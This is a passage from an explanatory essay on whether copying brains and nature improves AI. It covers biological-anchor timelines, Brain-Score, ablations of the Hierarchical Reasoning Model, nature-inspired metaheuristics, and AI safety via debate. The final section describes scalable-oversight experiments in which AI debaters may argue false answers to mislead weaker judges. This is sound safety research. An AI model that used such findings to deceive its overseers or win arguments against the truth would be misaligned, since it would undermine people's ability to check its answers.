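People have also used the brain to predict when AI will arrive. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a human brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second. He based this on the retina, the part of the nervous system whose calculations were best understood. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed, and AI to match people, in about 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but AI did not match people by 2010. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by 1999 Moravec had moved his prediction to 2040, while Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same method in about 2000 and predicted the late 2020s.

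Ajeya Cotra's report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, is the most careful attempt of this kind. She wanted to know when AI would become "transformative", meaning that it could speed up the growth of the world economy tenfold. She reasoned that running a brain-sized network is much cheaper than training one, so the quantity to estimate was the computation needed for training:

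training operations = F × H × D

- F is the number of operations the network performs in a second of its own experience. Cotra's central estimate for the human brain was 10<sup>15</sup>, and she allowed an artificial network ten times as many.
- H is the horizon, in seconds. Epoch AI explains it as how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse.
- D is the number of such stretches of experience that training requires. It grows with the number of connections, and Cotra expected about 300 trillion of those, slightly fewer than the brain has.

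She did not know which biological quantity was the right comparison, so she used six, called them anchors and gave each a probability.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training costs about 1,000 times what a brain computes by age 32 | 10<sup>27</sup> | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | Seconds or minutes are enough to judge a change | About 10<sup>31</sup> | 20% |
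| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | Hours or days | In between | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | Months or years | About 10<sup>38</sup> | 15% |
| Genome | The network has as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | Not a single figure | 10% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the work of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | Above 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |

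The two extreme anchors show how rough the arithmetic is. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, a brain performs 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a billion seconds, or 32 years. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, partly because Paul Christiano, an adviser on the report, had found that human inventions tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make as their natural counterparts. It was sensible to look for a reference class like this for copies of nature. For evolution, she assumed that tiny worms did most of the computing, at about 10<sup>25</sup> operations a second for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds.

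She also checked some anchors against existing AI. By her estimate, AlphaStar's whole training run used less computation than one second of evolution, so a strict believer in the evolution anchor should have expected AlphaStar to be about as capable as a primitive jellyfish. The genome anchor implied that training a mouse-sized network to learn new video games quickly would cost about $2 million, but nobody had managed that. These checks improve on Moravec's method because they give a reason to put less weight on a comparison that fails.

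Cotra then estimated how quickly computation would become cheaper, how much more companies would spend on it, and how much their algorithms would improve. *Biological Anchors* summarises the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky replied in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue, that the human brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that AI will match people once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and chips obviously use energy in completely different ways. He thought that they use computation just as differently, and that people take the comparison of computation seriously only because they know less about computation than about energy.

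He also argued that the computation needed for AI depends on how much its designers know, and that it falls every year by an amount nobody can learn from studying the brain. Cotra did account for progress in algorithms by assuming that the required computation halves every two or three years. Yudkowsky answered that this would mean algorithms had become only about 50 times as efficient between 2006 and 2021, so a programmer with 2006 methods and 50 times the computing power should be able to match any AI of 2021, which is very hard to believe.

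A colleague of Cotra's at the foundation defended the report, arguing that a forecast based on watts would also be worth reading if AI had improved steadily as it used more power and had shown insect-like abilities at about the power an insect uses. AI seemed to follow this pattern for computation but not for power. This is a good reply to the 20-watt comparison, because it gives evidence that computation belongs on a determination rule's list of features that fix performance. Yudkowsky's point about knowledge is that the list was incomplete, as a list for a ship would be if it left out viscosity.

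The colleague added that Cotra meant her figures as a soft upper limit. If people could eventually afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force, AI should arrive by the time they could, through that method or a cheaper one. Yudkowsky doubted that brute force would work at all.

### How the forecast fared

World growth has not sped up tenfold, so nobody can score the forecast on its own terms yet, but Scott Alexander, a blogger who follows AI forecasting, checked its assumptions in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Cotra came close on company spending and the price of computation, but she badly underestimated progress in algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year rather than the 30% she assumed. "Effective compute", which combines all three, grew 10.7-fold a year, while her figures implied 3.6-fold. *Takeoff speeds update* reports a wider gap for a later model built on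 hers, with actual growth of about 12-fold a year against a predicted 2.5-fold.

She based her estimate of algorithmic progress mostly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months. She assumed an even slower rate because she expected progress towards transformative AI to be harder, and noted that she had spent less time on this part than on any other. Later research found that progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy.

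A simplified calculation shows how much this mattered. GPT-3 took about 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train. Suppose transformative AI needs 10<sup>35</sup>, or 12 more powers of ten. If effective compute grows g-fold every year, the wait is

years = 12 / log₁₀ g

which is about 22 years for g = 3.6 and 12 years for g = 10.7. (Cotra's own date was later partly because she expected growth in spending to slow down.) Now suppose that the estimate taken from the brain is a thousand times too low. That adds only about five years at the slower rate and three at the faster one.

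So the forecast depended far more on the growth rate than on the brain. Alexander reports that a version of the model with the corrected rates gives 2030, which he counts in the method's favour. He also notes that dropping every anchor except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. But the date hardly moves when the brain estimate is off by a factor of a thousand, so it is weak evidence that the brain was the right thing to measure, since other large numbers would have done nearly as well.

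The people involved still disagree about who was right. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a discussion from December 2025, Yudkowsky called his critique "clearly correct in retrospect" and said that forecasters with nothing better should say "I don't know". Others replied that he had made predictions too, including an even-odds bet in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by 2030. They also pointed out that Cotra's report had predicted billion-dollar training runs by 2025. In 2022, a group of forecasters with excellent records on other subjects expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million and the largest of 2050 to cost only $300 million. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* thought the exercise had some value in private, but that nobody should publish an estimate with so many caveats.

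Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date was too late, but his reason has held up less well. He expected AI to arrive by a quite different method, and Alexander finds that no such change had happened by early 2026. Cotra chose the right method but misjudged the rate of progress. Neither of them relied much on the comparison with the brain for these judgments.

### Whether more brain-like networks perform better

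If neural networks work because they are like brains, the networks most like brains should tend to perform best. Researchers can test this in vision, where they can measure how similar a network is to the brain.

In 2018 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues introduced Brain-Score to compare neural networks with the brain. They used electrode recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys looking at pictures, and showed the same pictures to a network. A simple formula, fitted on some of the pictures, predicts each monkey neuron's response from the activity of the network's units. The better the formula predicts responses to the remaining pictures, the higher the network scores. The full score also counts how closely the network's mistakes match those of people and monkeys.

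Among networks below about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the more accurate ones also scored higher for likeness to the brain. Above that level, the correlation was much weaker. Drew Linsley and colleagues reported in 2023 that networks had since become worse, as their accuracy improved, at predicting how neurons respond in the inferotemporal cortex, the region that monkeys and people rely on most for recognising objects.

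Abdulkadir Gokce and Schrimpf ran a more controlled test in 2024. They evaluated over 600 networks trained under the same conditions, so they could vary size and the amount of data separately. As the networks grew, their behaviour kept becoming more like that of primates, but their match with neurons levelled off rather than declining. Linsley and colleagues compared networks that different groups had built in different ways, which may explain some of the disagreement.

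Neither result fits well with the idea that resembling the brain improves performance. More likely, brains and networks resemble each other because they face the same task, and any two decent solutions to it have some things in common. If so, good performance produces the likeness, up to a point, and engineers who want more accuracy have no reason to aim for a higher Brain-Score.

A designer might hope to borrow more from the brain than its accuracy. People can still recognise a cat in a grainy photograph, but a network can misclassify an image after changes too small for a person to notice. In 2020, Joel Dapello and colleagues found that networks were less prone to these errors when their units better matched the primary visual cortex, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex. This was only a correlation, so they replaced the first layers of several standard networks with a fixed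 simulation of the primary visual cortex and trained the rest as usual. The simulation included edge detectors set from monkey data and the random variation of real neurons.

The altered networks were slightly less accurate on clean images. On a combined test of deliberately misleading and corrupted images, they did 18% better than the originals and 3% better than the best existing defences. Dapello and colleagues also analysed the simulation's components and found that all of them contributed. The 3% lead is small, and one of the components is random noise, which engineers already used as a defence without copying it from monkeys. Still, the researchers had named the part they were borrowing and the property they expected from it, and then measured whether that part produced the property.

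## Brain-inspired and nature-inspired algorithms tested without the borrowed part

Dapello and colleagues added a brain-like part to networks that already worked and measured the difference. In an ablation, researchers instead remove the part that makes a system resemble its source. If performance doesn't fall, the resemblance did not produce that performance.

Removing a part is a crude form of ablation. A car without a gearbox won't move, but this doesn't show that its gearbox was better than an ordinary one. Researchers therefore often replace the borrowed component with an ordinary one and keep everything else the same, which gives them a matched baseline. The baseline should be the same size as the original, learn from the same data and use about as much computation, because a difference in any of these can change the score by itself.

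The results of even a careful ablation apply only to the tasks tested and the parts left in. A twin-engine airliner can fly on either engine, so someone who switched them off one at a time might wrongly conclude that it needed neither.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025 Sapient Intelligence, an AI company in Singapore, released a small network called the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). It has 27 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, while the largest language models have more than ten thousand times as many. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) modelled it on the brain, where higher areas of the cortex work slowly and guide faster lower areas. Guan Wang, the company's founder, said in a press release on ACN Newswire that Sapient chose a brain-inspired design "because nature has already spent billions of years perfecting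 it".

HRM consists of a fast module and a slow module, each of them a small transformer. The fast module keeps a state z_L and the slow one a state z_H, and they update these states by the rules

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x)

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

where x is the puzzle. The fast module updates twice, then the slow one updates once, and after two such cycles the network produces a draft answer. An outer loop can then feed both states back in for another round, up to 16 rounds in all.

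The company's best-known result was on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows two or three examples of a hidden rule, and the solver has two attempts at applying the rule to a new grid. HRM scored 40.3%, which the test's organisers report as 41%. A transformer of the same size scored about half as much. Wang and colleagues credit the gain to the two-speed design and the adaptive outer loop together, so their comparison can't show which of them mattered.

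They also compared HRM with the brains of mice, using a measure of how many independent directions a system's activity varies in:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + ...)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + ...)

Each λ is the amount of variation in one direction. The PR is 4 when the variation is spread equally across four directions, and 1 when it is all in one direction. After training on Sudoku, the slow module had a PR of about 90 and the fast one about 30, a ratio of 3. In mice, the corresponding ratio between higher and lower areas of the cortex is about 2.25. Before training, both modules had a PR of about 41, so the difference came from learning. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational. It shows another similarity to the brain, but not that the similarity helps the model solve puzzles.

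### An ordinary transformer in place of the hierarchy

In August 2025, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published its own analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM solved 32% of 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks, which are not available online. The foundation considered the 9-point drop on the high side of normal, but a model that had only fitted the public tasks might have fallen to 10% or less. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder version, HRM scored 2%.

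The researchers then changed one part of the system at a time.

| Change | Result on public ARC-AGI-1 tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer of equal size instead of the fast and slow modules | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| One refinement pass instead of none | 13 points higher |
| Up to eight rounds of the outer loop instead of one | About twice the score |
| Training on the evaluation tasks alone | 31% instead of 41% |
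| 300 altered copies of each task instead of 1,000 | Close to the best score |

With a single round, HRM and the transformer did equally well. HRM was ahead with more rounds, though its lead shrank as the number grew further. Nobody had tuned the transformer's settings, and HRM also did more computation. In each round it applies a four-layer module six times, which makes 24 layers of work, while an eight-layer transformer with as many parameters does only eight. Both differences probably favoured HRM, so the two speeds may have contributed less than 5 points. Extra computation doesn't always help, though, since HRM got worse when the researchers gave its modules more steps. Chance may also have affected the gap, because a score near 40% on 400 tasks has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 400), or about 2.4 points.

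The outer loop made a much larger difference, mostly during training. A network trained with up to 16 rounds but tested with only one beat a network trained with one round by more than 15 points, so extra computation at test time can't explain the gap. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) describes the same pattern in a related network, which got 38.25% of tasks right after its first step and 40.5% at the end.

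Wang and colleagues trained HRM on 960 tasks, including the worked examples, but not the test answers, from the 400 tasks used to test it. When ARC Prize trained it without the other 560 tasks, it still scored 31%, about three-quarters of its original score. Most of HRM's ability therefore came from training on the worked examples for the test puzzles. HRM also identifies each puzzle by a label that it must have seen in training, so it can't attempt a new puzzle without more training. A person can, so anyone told that a network reasons like a brain would probably expect the network to do the same.

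### Which part came from the brain

A defender of the analogy could fairly reply that the borrowed part passed the test if that part was the refinement loop. Wang and colleagues named three principles of the brain as their inspiration, and one was feedback loops that repeatedly refine an answer.

But the designers also credited other features to the brain, linking the training signal at the end of each round to brain rhythms and the stopping rule to the psychology of fast and slow thinking. When designers attribute that many parts to one source system, an ablation is likely to show that at least one of them helps, and they can then cite that part in support of the analogy. The same problem arises when they try ten admired systems and mention only the one that fits.

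Refinement loops are also common in methods that don't resemble a brain. One way to find the square root of 2 is to start with a guess g and repeatedly replace it with the average of g and 2/g. Starting from 1, this gives 1.5, then 1.417, then 1.4142. ARC Prize compares HRM's loop to one in an earlier network, the Universal Transformer. The success of such a loop is therefore weak evidence that copying more of the brain would help. HRM's two speeds are more distinctive of the brain, but they did little to improve its performance.

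### A smaller network without the biology

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) complained that HRM's biological arguments made it hard to tell which parts helped and why. She built the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has 7 million parameters and uses one two-layer network in place of HRM's two networks. TRM scored 44.6% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 40.3% and 5.0% for HRM. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that her paper won first place among the competition's papers.

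She also tested variants on very hard Sudoku puzzles.

| Network | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% |
| TRM | 87.4% |
| TRM with separate fast and slow networks | 82.4% |
| TRM with seven states | 77.6% |
| TRM with one state | 71.9% |
| TRM with HRM's learning rule | 56.5% |

The last row counts most against the analogy. HRM sends error corrections back through only the final update of each module. Wang and colleagues defended this partly by arguing that a brain is unlikely to store a full record of its past states. When Jolicoeur-Martineau sent the corrections back through a whole cycle instead, accuracy rose by 31 points, so a choice made partly for its biological plausibility seems to have hurt performance.

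HRM's designers were right to use two states, however, since one state or seven did worse. Jolicoeur-Martineau's explanation, which doesn't rely on a hierarchy, is that one state holds the current answer and the other holds working notes. A network that has to keep both in one state does worse, as a person might if they could write only in the answer boxes.

The row with separate networks is less informative, because two networks have twice as many parameters and may have overfitted the 1,000 training puzzles. Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, repeated the comparison with equal numbers of parameters. A shared module did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, while separate modules did slightly better on Sudoku and the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. They also trained a network with no repetition. It scored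 33.5% on ARC-AGI-1, fairly close to HRM's 40.3%, but solved only 8% of mazes, compared with HRM's 71%. Someone who looked only at the ARC results would therefore greatly underestimate how much repetition can matter.

One of the largest effects in that study came from how training examples were grouped, which is unrelated to brains. On unfamiliar Game of Life problems, accuracy was 63% when the network processed 8,192 examples at once before each update and 38% when it processed them in four portions.

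Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed HRM's slow module and doubled the size of the fast module to compensate. The results were similar or slightly better, and the run took 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes.

What the slow and fast modules do also depends on the puzzle, so it is doubtful that the slow one plans while the fast one carries out the details. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, interfered with the two modules' states while HRM was working. In Sudoku, the slow state held the partial solution, and freezing the fast state made almost no difference. In mazes, the partial path was mostly in the fast state. From the fourth step onwards, replacing the fast state with one from another maze cut the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points, while swapping the slow state had little effect until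 the end. The names "high-level" and "low-level" describe how often the modules update.

There is some evidence on the other side. *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers* (Han, 2026) compared a two-speed language model with a flat one that repeats a single block. The flat model did much worse, getting stuck at a loss of about 7.6 in five separate runs. But a loss of 7.6 is equivalent to spreading probability evenly over e<sup>7.6</sup>, or about 2,000, possible next words or word fragments. The flat model had therefore learned very little, and it may simply have trained badly.

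Sapient has kept both HRM's design and the comparison to the brain. Roytburg (2025), in *Two Gen Zers turned down millions from Elon Musk*, quotes co-founder William Chen crediting the change in architecture and saying of HRM, "It's not guessing. It's thinking." *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, describing HRM as settling on the first stable answer it finds, which is sometimes wrong.

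In May 2026 Sapient Intelligence (2026) launched a language model, HRM-Text, which it said mirrors how the brain solves problems. The model scored 60.7% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after training on far less text than its competitors. According to *HRM-Text* (2026), the company kept the two speeds but now sends error corrections back through as many as five steps. It also trained the model only on questions paired with answers, so a comparison with ordinary language models can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the data.

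Small networks have since improved on the ARC puzzles. In 2026 a network with 13.6 million parameters, built by Shakhvalieva and colleagues, scored 59.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 11.7% on ARC-AGI-2. Much larger systems had already done better. According to Jolicoeur-Martineau, one built on the language model Grok-4 scored 79.6% and 29.4% in 2025. ARC Prize reports that the best entry in its 2025 competition scored 24% on private ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

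### Cooling metal and ant trails

Programmers have also imitated natural systems other than brains. Many metaheuristics, which are general methods for finding a good solution when there are too many possibilities for any computer to check, are named after animals or physical processes. People who schedule flights or lay out circuits often face such problems. The number of possibilities grows quickly: a salesman who visits 20 cities and returns home has 19!/2, or about 6 × 10¹⁶, possible routes.

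Simulated annealing is the best example of a comparison that carried real content. A metal that cools slowly settles into an orderly arrangement with low energy, while one that cools too fast keeps its defects. In 1953 Nicholas Metropolis and colleagues found a simple way to simulate matter at a temperature T. The program proposes a small random change. It accepts any change that lowers the energy, and accepts one that raises the energy by Δ with probability

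exp(−Δ/T)

In 1983 Scott Kirkpatrick, Daniel Gelatt and Mario Vecchi used the same rule on engineering problems, replacing energy with the quantity to be minimized, such as the length of a route. If a change would make a route 10 km longer, the program accepts it 37% of the time at a temperature of 10 and less than 1% of the time at a temperature of 2. The temperature falls as the program runs, so the search can leave mediocre solutions early on but rarely accepts much longer routes later.

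The mathematics carries over because it never mentions atoms. Take two solutions, A and B, with B costing Δ more. The program moves from A to B with probability exp(−Δ/T) when B comes up, and always accepts the move back. In the long run the moves in each direction must balance, so

P(A) × exp(−Δ/T) = P(B)

which is the law that physicists use for matter in equilibrium. It holds for routes, timetables or anything else with a cost, as long as the program is equally likely to propose a move and its reverse and can eventually reach every solution.

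In 1988 the engineer Bruce Hajek proved how slowly the temperature has to fall. Let it be c/log(k + 1) at step k, and let d be the depth of the deepest trap, meaning the smallest climb that leads out of it to something better. The chance of making that climb at step k is then roughly

exp(−d/T) = (k + 1)<sup>−d/c</sup>

If c is at least d, these chances add up to infinity, so the search always has more opportunities to escape, and the probability that it is at a best solution approaches 1. If c is smaller, the sum is finite and the search can stay trapped forever.

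The theorem is less useful than it sounds. With c = 10, the temperature takes about 22,000 steps to fall to 1 and about 485 million to fall to 0.5. Most users cool much faster, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The guarantee is also weak, since trying solutions at random and keeping the best would eventually succeed too. But the theorem shows why slow cooling matters in the new setting, and most borrowed features lack that kind of support.

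Ant colony optimisation borrowed a mechanism rather than a body of mathematics. In 1989 Simon Goss and colleagues gave ants a choice between two branches of a bridge, one twice as long as the other. Ants on the short branch got back sooner, so scent built up there first and attracted more ants. Marco Dorigo turned this into an algorithm in the early 1990s. Simulated ants build routes between cities, choosing each next city with a probability proportional to

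(scent)<sup>α</sup> × (1/distance)<sup>β</sup>

and then leave more scent on the roads of shorter routes. Suppose two roads of 5 km and 10 km have equal scent, with α = 1 and β = 2. An ant takes the shorter one 80% of the time. If the longer road gains four times as much scent, the choice becomes even.

Setting α to 0 removes the scent, which is the part borrowed from ants, and leaves a program that mostly heads for the nearest city. Setting β to 0 leaves only the scent, and Dorigo and Thomas Stützle explain in their 2004 textbook, *Ant Colony Optimization*, that this generally gives poor results too. The algorithm's performance therefore depends partly on the scent and partly on a knowledge of distances that real ants lack. The designers also made the scent fade quickly. Goss's ants lacked this advantage and kept using the long branch when the short one was added after half an hour. Mathematicians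 have since proved that some versions converge, but they had to work from the algorithm itself because entomology had no such theorem.

### Harmony search without the music

In 2001 Zong Woo Geem and colleagues introduced harmony search, an algorithm they presented as an imitation of musicians improvising. It matches, step by step, a method from evolution strategies, a family that German engineers had developed decades earlier, and in 2010 Dennis Weyland argued in *A Rigorous Analysis of the Harmony Search Algorithm* that it was a special case of them.

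| Harmony search | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|
| Keep a memory of several harmonies | Keep a population of several parents |
| Take each note from a randomly chosen harmony in the memory | Take each value from a randomly chosen parent |
| Sometimes shift the pitch a little, or play a random note | Mutate some of the values |
| Replace the worst harmony if the new one sounds better | Drop the worst of the parents and the child |

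Suppose the program is minimizing x² + y², and its memory holds the harmonies (3, 1), (2, 5) and (4, 4), which score 10, 29 and 32. The program takes x = 2 from the second harmony and y = 1 from the first, then shifts the 1 to 1.2. The new harmony scores 2² + 1.2² = 5.44, so it replaces (4, 4). Someone running an evolution strategy would do the same arithmetic but call (2, 1.2) a child instead of a harmony.

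Harmony search's settings also translate exactly into mutation rates for an evolution strategy. For example, if harmony search takes 90% of values from memory and shifts 30% of those, then 63% of values stay the same, 27% move slightly and 10% are random. The best possible harmony search therefore can't beat the best possible evolution strategy.

Such a translation is a stricter test than an ablation because it removes the metaphor but keeps every operation. Geem disputed Weyland's conclusion in a reply, *Survival of the Fittest Algorithm or the Novelest Algorithm?*, and an algorithm can be useful without being new. But if harmony search works, music isn't the reason. People have recommended the same steps for their likeness to natural selection and for their likeness to a jazz band, which suggests that such likenesses are easy to find.

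### Wolves, whales and the centre of the map

In *Metaheuristics: The Metaphor Exposed* (2015), Kenneth Sörensen argued that a "tsunami" of supposedly novel methods, based on things such as insects, flowing water and musicians, was leading the field away from scientific rigour. Felipe Campelo and Claus Aranha's online *Evolutionary Computation Bestiary* now lists more than 200 such algorithms.

In *Exposing the Grey Wolf, Moth-Flame, Whale, Firefly, Bat, and Antlion Algorithms* (2023), Christian Camacho-Villalón, Dorigo and Stützle rewrote six of the most popular nature-inspired algorithms in standard terms and compared their components with older methods. They found ideas that researchers already knew, mostly from particle swarm optimisation, a 1995 method in which candidate solutions move towards the best positions found so far. Dorigo invented ant colony optimisation, so he is unlikely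 to object to animal-inspired algorithms in principle.

Papers introducing nature-inspired algorithms often reported that the new algorithms beat established ones. Jakub Kudela found one reason in *A Critical Problem in Benchmarking and Analysis of Evolutionary Computation Methods* (2022). Several standard test problems have their best solution at the exact centre of the search area, often at zero, and some new algorithms drift towards the centre whatever the problem.

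The grey wolf algorithm shows how this can happen. In simplified form, with one leader at position p, a wolf at x moves to

p − A × |C × p − x|

where C is a random number between 0 and 2, and A is a random number whose range shrinks during the run. Suppose the wolf has caught up with the leader, so that x = p. The size of its next step is then |A| × |C − 1| × |p|. At p = 0 the step is zero, and the wolf stays exactly where it is. At p = 100 it jumps away by about 50 × |A| on average, even if 100 is the right answer. Real wolves have no such fondness for one point on the map. The bias comes from multiplying the leader's position by C, and the story about hunting makes it harder to notice.

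To correct for this, Kudela moved the best solution away from the centre, which leaves the problem just as hard for an unbiased method. He tested seven recent algorithms, all biased towards the centre, against two long-established ones. On the shifted and more advanced problems, only one of the seven was consistently better than the older pair. Three performed about as well as the pair, two did very badly, and one was barely better than guessing at random. He later checked 90 methods from 1987 to 2022 and found the bias in 47, the earliest from 2012.

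### Metaphors as a source of ideas

The usual defence of these comparisons is that they help people invent things. Kirkpatrick and his colleagues might not have thought of deliberately accepting worse solutions without knowing how metals cool, and ant trails suggested a way to share findings among many searches. Trying an algorithm also takes little effort, so a low rate of success is tolerable if the trials are fair. But this defence doesn't justify confidence that the next animal-inspired algorithm will work. Simulated annealing and ant colony algorithms are famous because they held up, and in Kudela's small sample one new method in seven did.

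Particle swarm optimisation is perhaps the best example in defence of analogies to nature. James Kennedy and Russell Eberhart began with a simulation of flocking birds, in which each bird matched its speed and direction to its nearest neighbour's and sometimes changed course at random, which they called "craziness". They then gave the birds a target to find and began removing features. The program worked just as well without the craziness. When they also removed the matching, the birds no longer moved like a flock, but they found the target slightly faster.

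## AI systems modelled on courts, debates and organisations, and how they performed

Kennedy and Eberhart learned what flocking contributed to their program by removing it. Researchers have tested AI systems modelled on human institutions in a similar way, by removing the opposing advocate from an AI courtroom, replacing discussions with votes, and giving one program the work of a whole team.

### Two arguments for AI debate

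People often train AI systems by judging their answers, which stops working when the answers are too hard to judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggested having a second AI point out the flaws. Two AIs state their answers to a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. One wins only if the other loses. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, AIs that practise against each other should learn to be honest.

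Suppose someone asks two AIs, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge needs to hear only the line of argument that decides between the two places, not everything about both.

As part of the case for debate between AIs, Irving and colleagues compare it to legal argument, where expert witnesses explain technical matters to juries who know nothing about them. They note that debate differs because neither AI has to defend an assigned side, so both can give the same answer, and because an AI can win by refuting just one of its opponent's points. They think knowing when legal arguments reach the truth would help people design debates, but they don't claim that debate will work because courts do.

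Their other argument would be just as good if courts had never existed. It comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time or memory they take. Replace the human judge with a program H that can do only a modest amount of work, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input. The range of questions that H can settle grows as the AIs join in:

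- With no AI, H answers the question q by itself. It can settle only problems that are easy to solve, a class called P.
- With one AI, H checks a proposed solution x. It can now settle problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find, as in a very large Sudoku. This class is called NP.
- With two AIs, Alice proposes x and Bob looks for an objection y. Alice wins if some x survives every possible y.
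- With many rounds, Alice and Bob keep alternating, and the right answer is yes if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ... H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, ...)

where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Formulas of this kind cover PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a hard question. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13).

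1. Alice has to split her count, and says there are four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob knows the second figure is false and challenges it.
2. Alice says there is one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob challenges the second figure again.
3. Alice says there is one from 13 to 14 and one from 15 to 16. Bob challenges the last figure.
4. Alice now has to name a prime, and says 15. The judge divides 15 by 3, and Bob wins.

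The judge only had to add small numbers and test one of them. Each round halves the range, so 100 rounds would be enough to expose a false count of the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰). If Alice's total and splits are all correct, Bob has no false count to challenge.

This proof is much stronger support than the likeness to a court, but it assumes that both AIs play perfectly and that the judge never gets the last step wrong. Irving and colleagues call the results analogies too, because real AIs and people meet neither condition. They worried especially that judges might reject true statements that conflict with their existing beliefs, and suggested a majority vote of several judges as one remedy. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) later relaxed the first condition, describing debates in which the AI arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even when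 its computing time is limited.

Irving and colleagues also tried a small version with handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to name a false digit in advance, the honest player won on 88.9% of images. Without that rule, the honest player won on 74.4%, so the rule accounted for about half of the improvement. Neither player could lie about the pixels, a protection that judges of ordinary arguments seldom have.

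### What the judge was missing

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate with language models. The debaters had read a science-fiction story that the judge had not. Each debater defended one of two answers to a question about the story, and software marked which of their quotations came from the story. The researchers compared this with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer, which is right half the time, while the judge asks it questions.

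| What the judge had | AI judges correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 48% | 60% |
| A consultant | 54% | 78% |
| Two debaters | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | Probably at least 89% |

More persuasive debaters made the AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants, who argued without an opponent, made them less accurate. This is good evidence that having an opponent matters. But the judges in this experiment lacked facts that the debaters had and could prove by quoting, much as a jury lacks facts that witnesses have.

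In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks they tried. On several tasks, such as mathematics and logic, a weaker judge saw the same material as the debaters, and debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. On the reading tasks, giving the judge the text worked better than debate. Much of the benefit that Khan and colleagues measured may therefore have come from giving the judge missing facts.

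Human judges can also start with false beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, and debate raised their accuracy by 6.9% while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life. About half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Reading a debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

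Much of the improvement from 41% to 57.6% after debate could have come from confusion. There were two possible answers, so people whom the debate had merely confused would have been right about 50% of the time. The percentages correspond to 92 people, so 57.6% is only about one and a half standard errors better than guessing. The debates evidently weakened false beliefs, but it is less certain that they led people to the right answer.

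AI judges in the same study usually answered correctly without a debate, and adding one had mixed effects on their accuracy. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

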